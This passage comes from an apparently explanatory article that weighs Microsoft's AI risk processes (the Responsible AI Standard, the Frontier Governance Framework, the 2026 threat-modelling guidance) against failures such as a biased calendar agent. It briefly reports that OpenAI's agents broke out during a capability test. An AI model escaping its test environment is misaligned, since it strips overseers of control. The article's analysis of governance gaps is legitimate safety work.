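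In February 2026, Microsoft pointed out that multiplying likelihood by impact can make a failure seem negligible even when it happens often. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen a thousand times a day in a product with a billion daily interactions. Microsoft recommends using impact to prioritize failures and likelihood to decide how to respond. Rare disasters may need a person to step in, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

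### Microsoft's other processes

Microsoft can fairly say that MSRC was never meant to handle all of these failures. The company's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for product teams, covers many harms that involve no attacker. The second version, from June 2022, requires teams to assess early in development whom a system could harm and how. It sets goals for accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. The fairness goals cover worse service for some demographic groups and unequal allocation of resources such as jobs and credit. Bryan and colleagues drew on the standard to decide what counted as a safety failure.

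A team building the calendar agent should therefore have asked whether it would serve some people worse than others, although people outside the United States are not an obvious demographic group. Microsoft has published the standard and a blank assessment form, and it reports on its responsible AI work every year. It does not appear to publish completed assessments routinely, so outsiders usually can't see how a team judged a particular harm.

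Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, rates the risk from the company's most capable models as low, medium, high or critical. It rates each of three dangerous abilities separately: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough, and to publish information about a model's capabilities and risk classification, leaving out details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

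Under the framework, the hacking ability of OpenAI's agents would count as serious. But its levels mainly describe what a model can do, and two equally skilled models could differ greatly in how readily they ignore their instructions. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of the abilities that such a framework requires a company to measure. None of the three abilities covers biased calendars or emotional dependence.

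The February 2026 guidance comes closest to covering all these failures. It is about threat modelling, which means working out at the design stage what could go wrong, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. Its examples include people trusting an AI system's wrong answers, overestimating its intelligence or using it for something its designers never intended. It includes users' safety and trust, alongside data, among the things to protect, and warns that a system may work less well in some languages and cultures. It also calls for a response plan for every threat, including unlikely ones.

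The guidance deals better with rare disasters than with small, common harms. A team that puts impact first would rank one late meeting near the bottom, unless it counted all 78,000 late meetings together. A shorter version of the guidance, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, mentions overreliance but tells teams to base their misuse scenarios on "adversarial intent", which could lead them back to looking mainly for attackers.

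The shorter version does include one measure of success that would help with the calendar agent, which is that teams find misuse and anomalies mainly through their own logs, without waiting for users to report them. Microsoft publishes this advice for other companies but doesn't generally publish its own teams' threat models.
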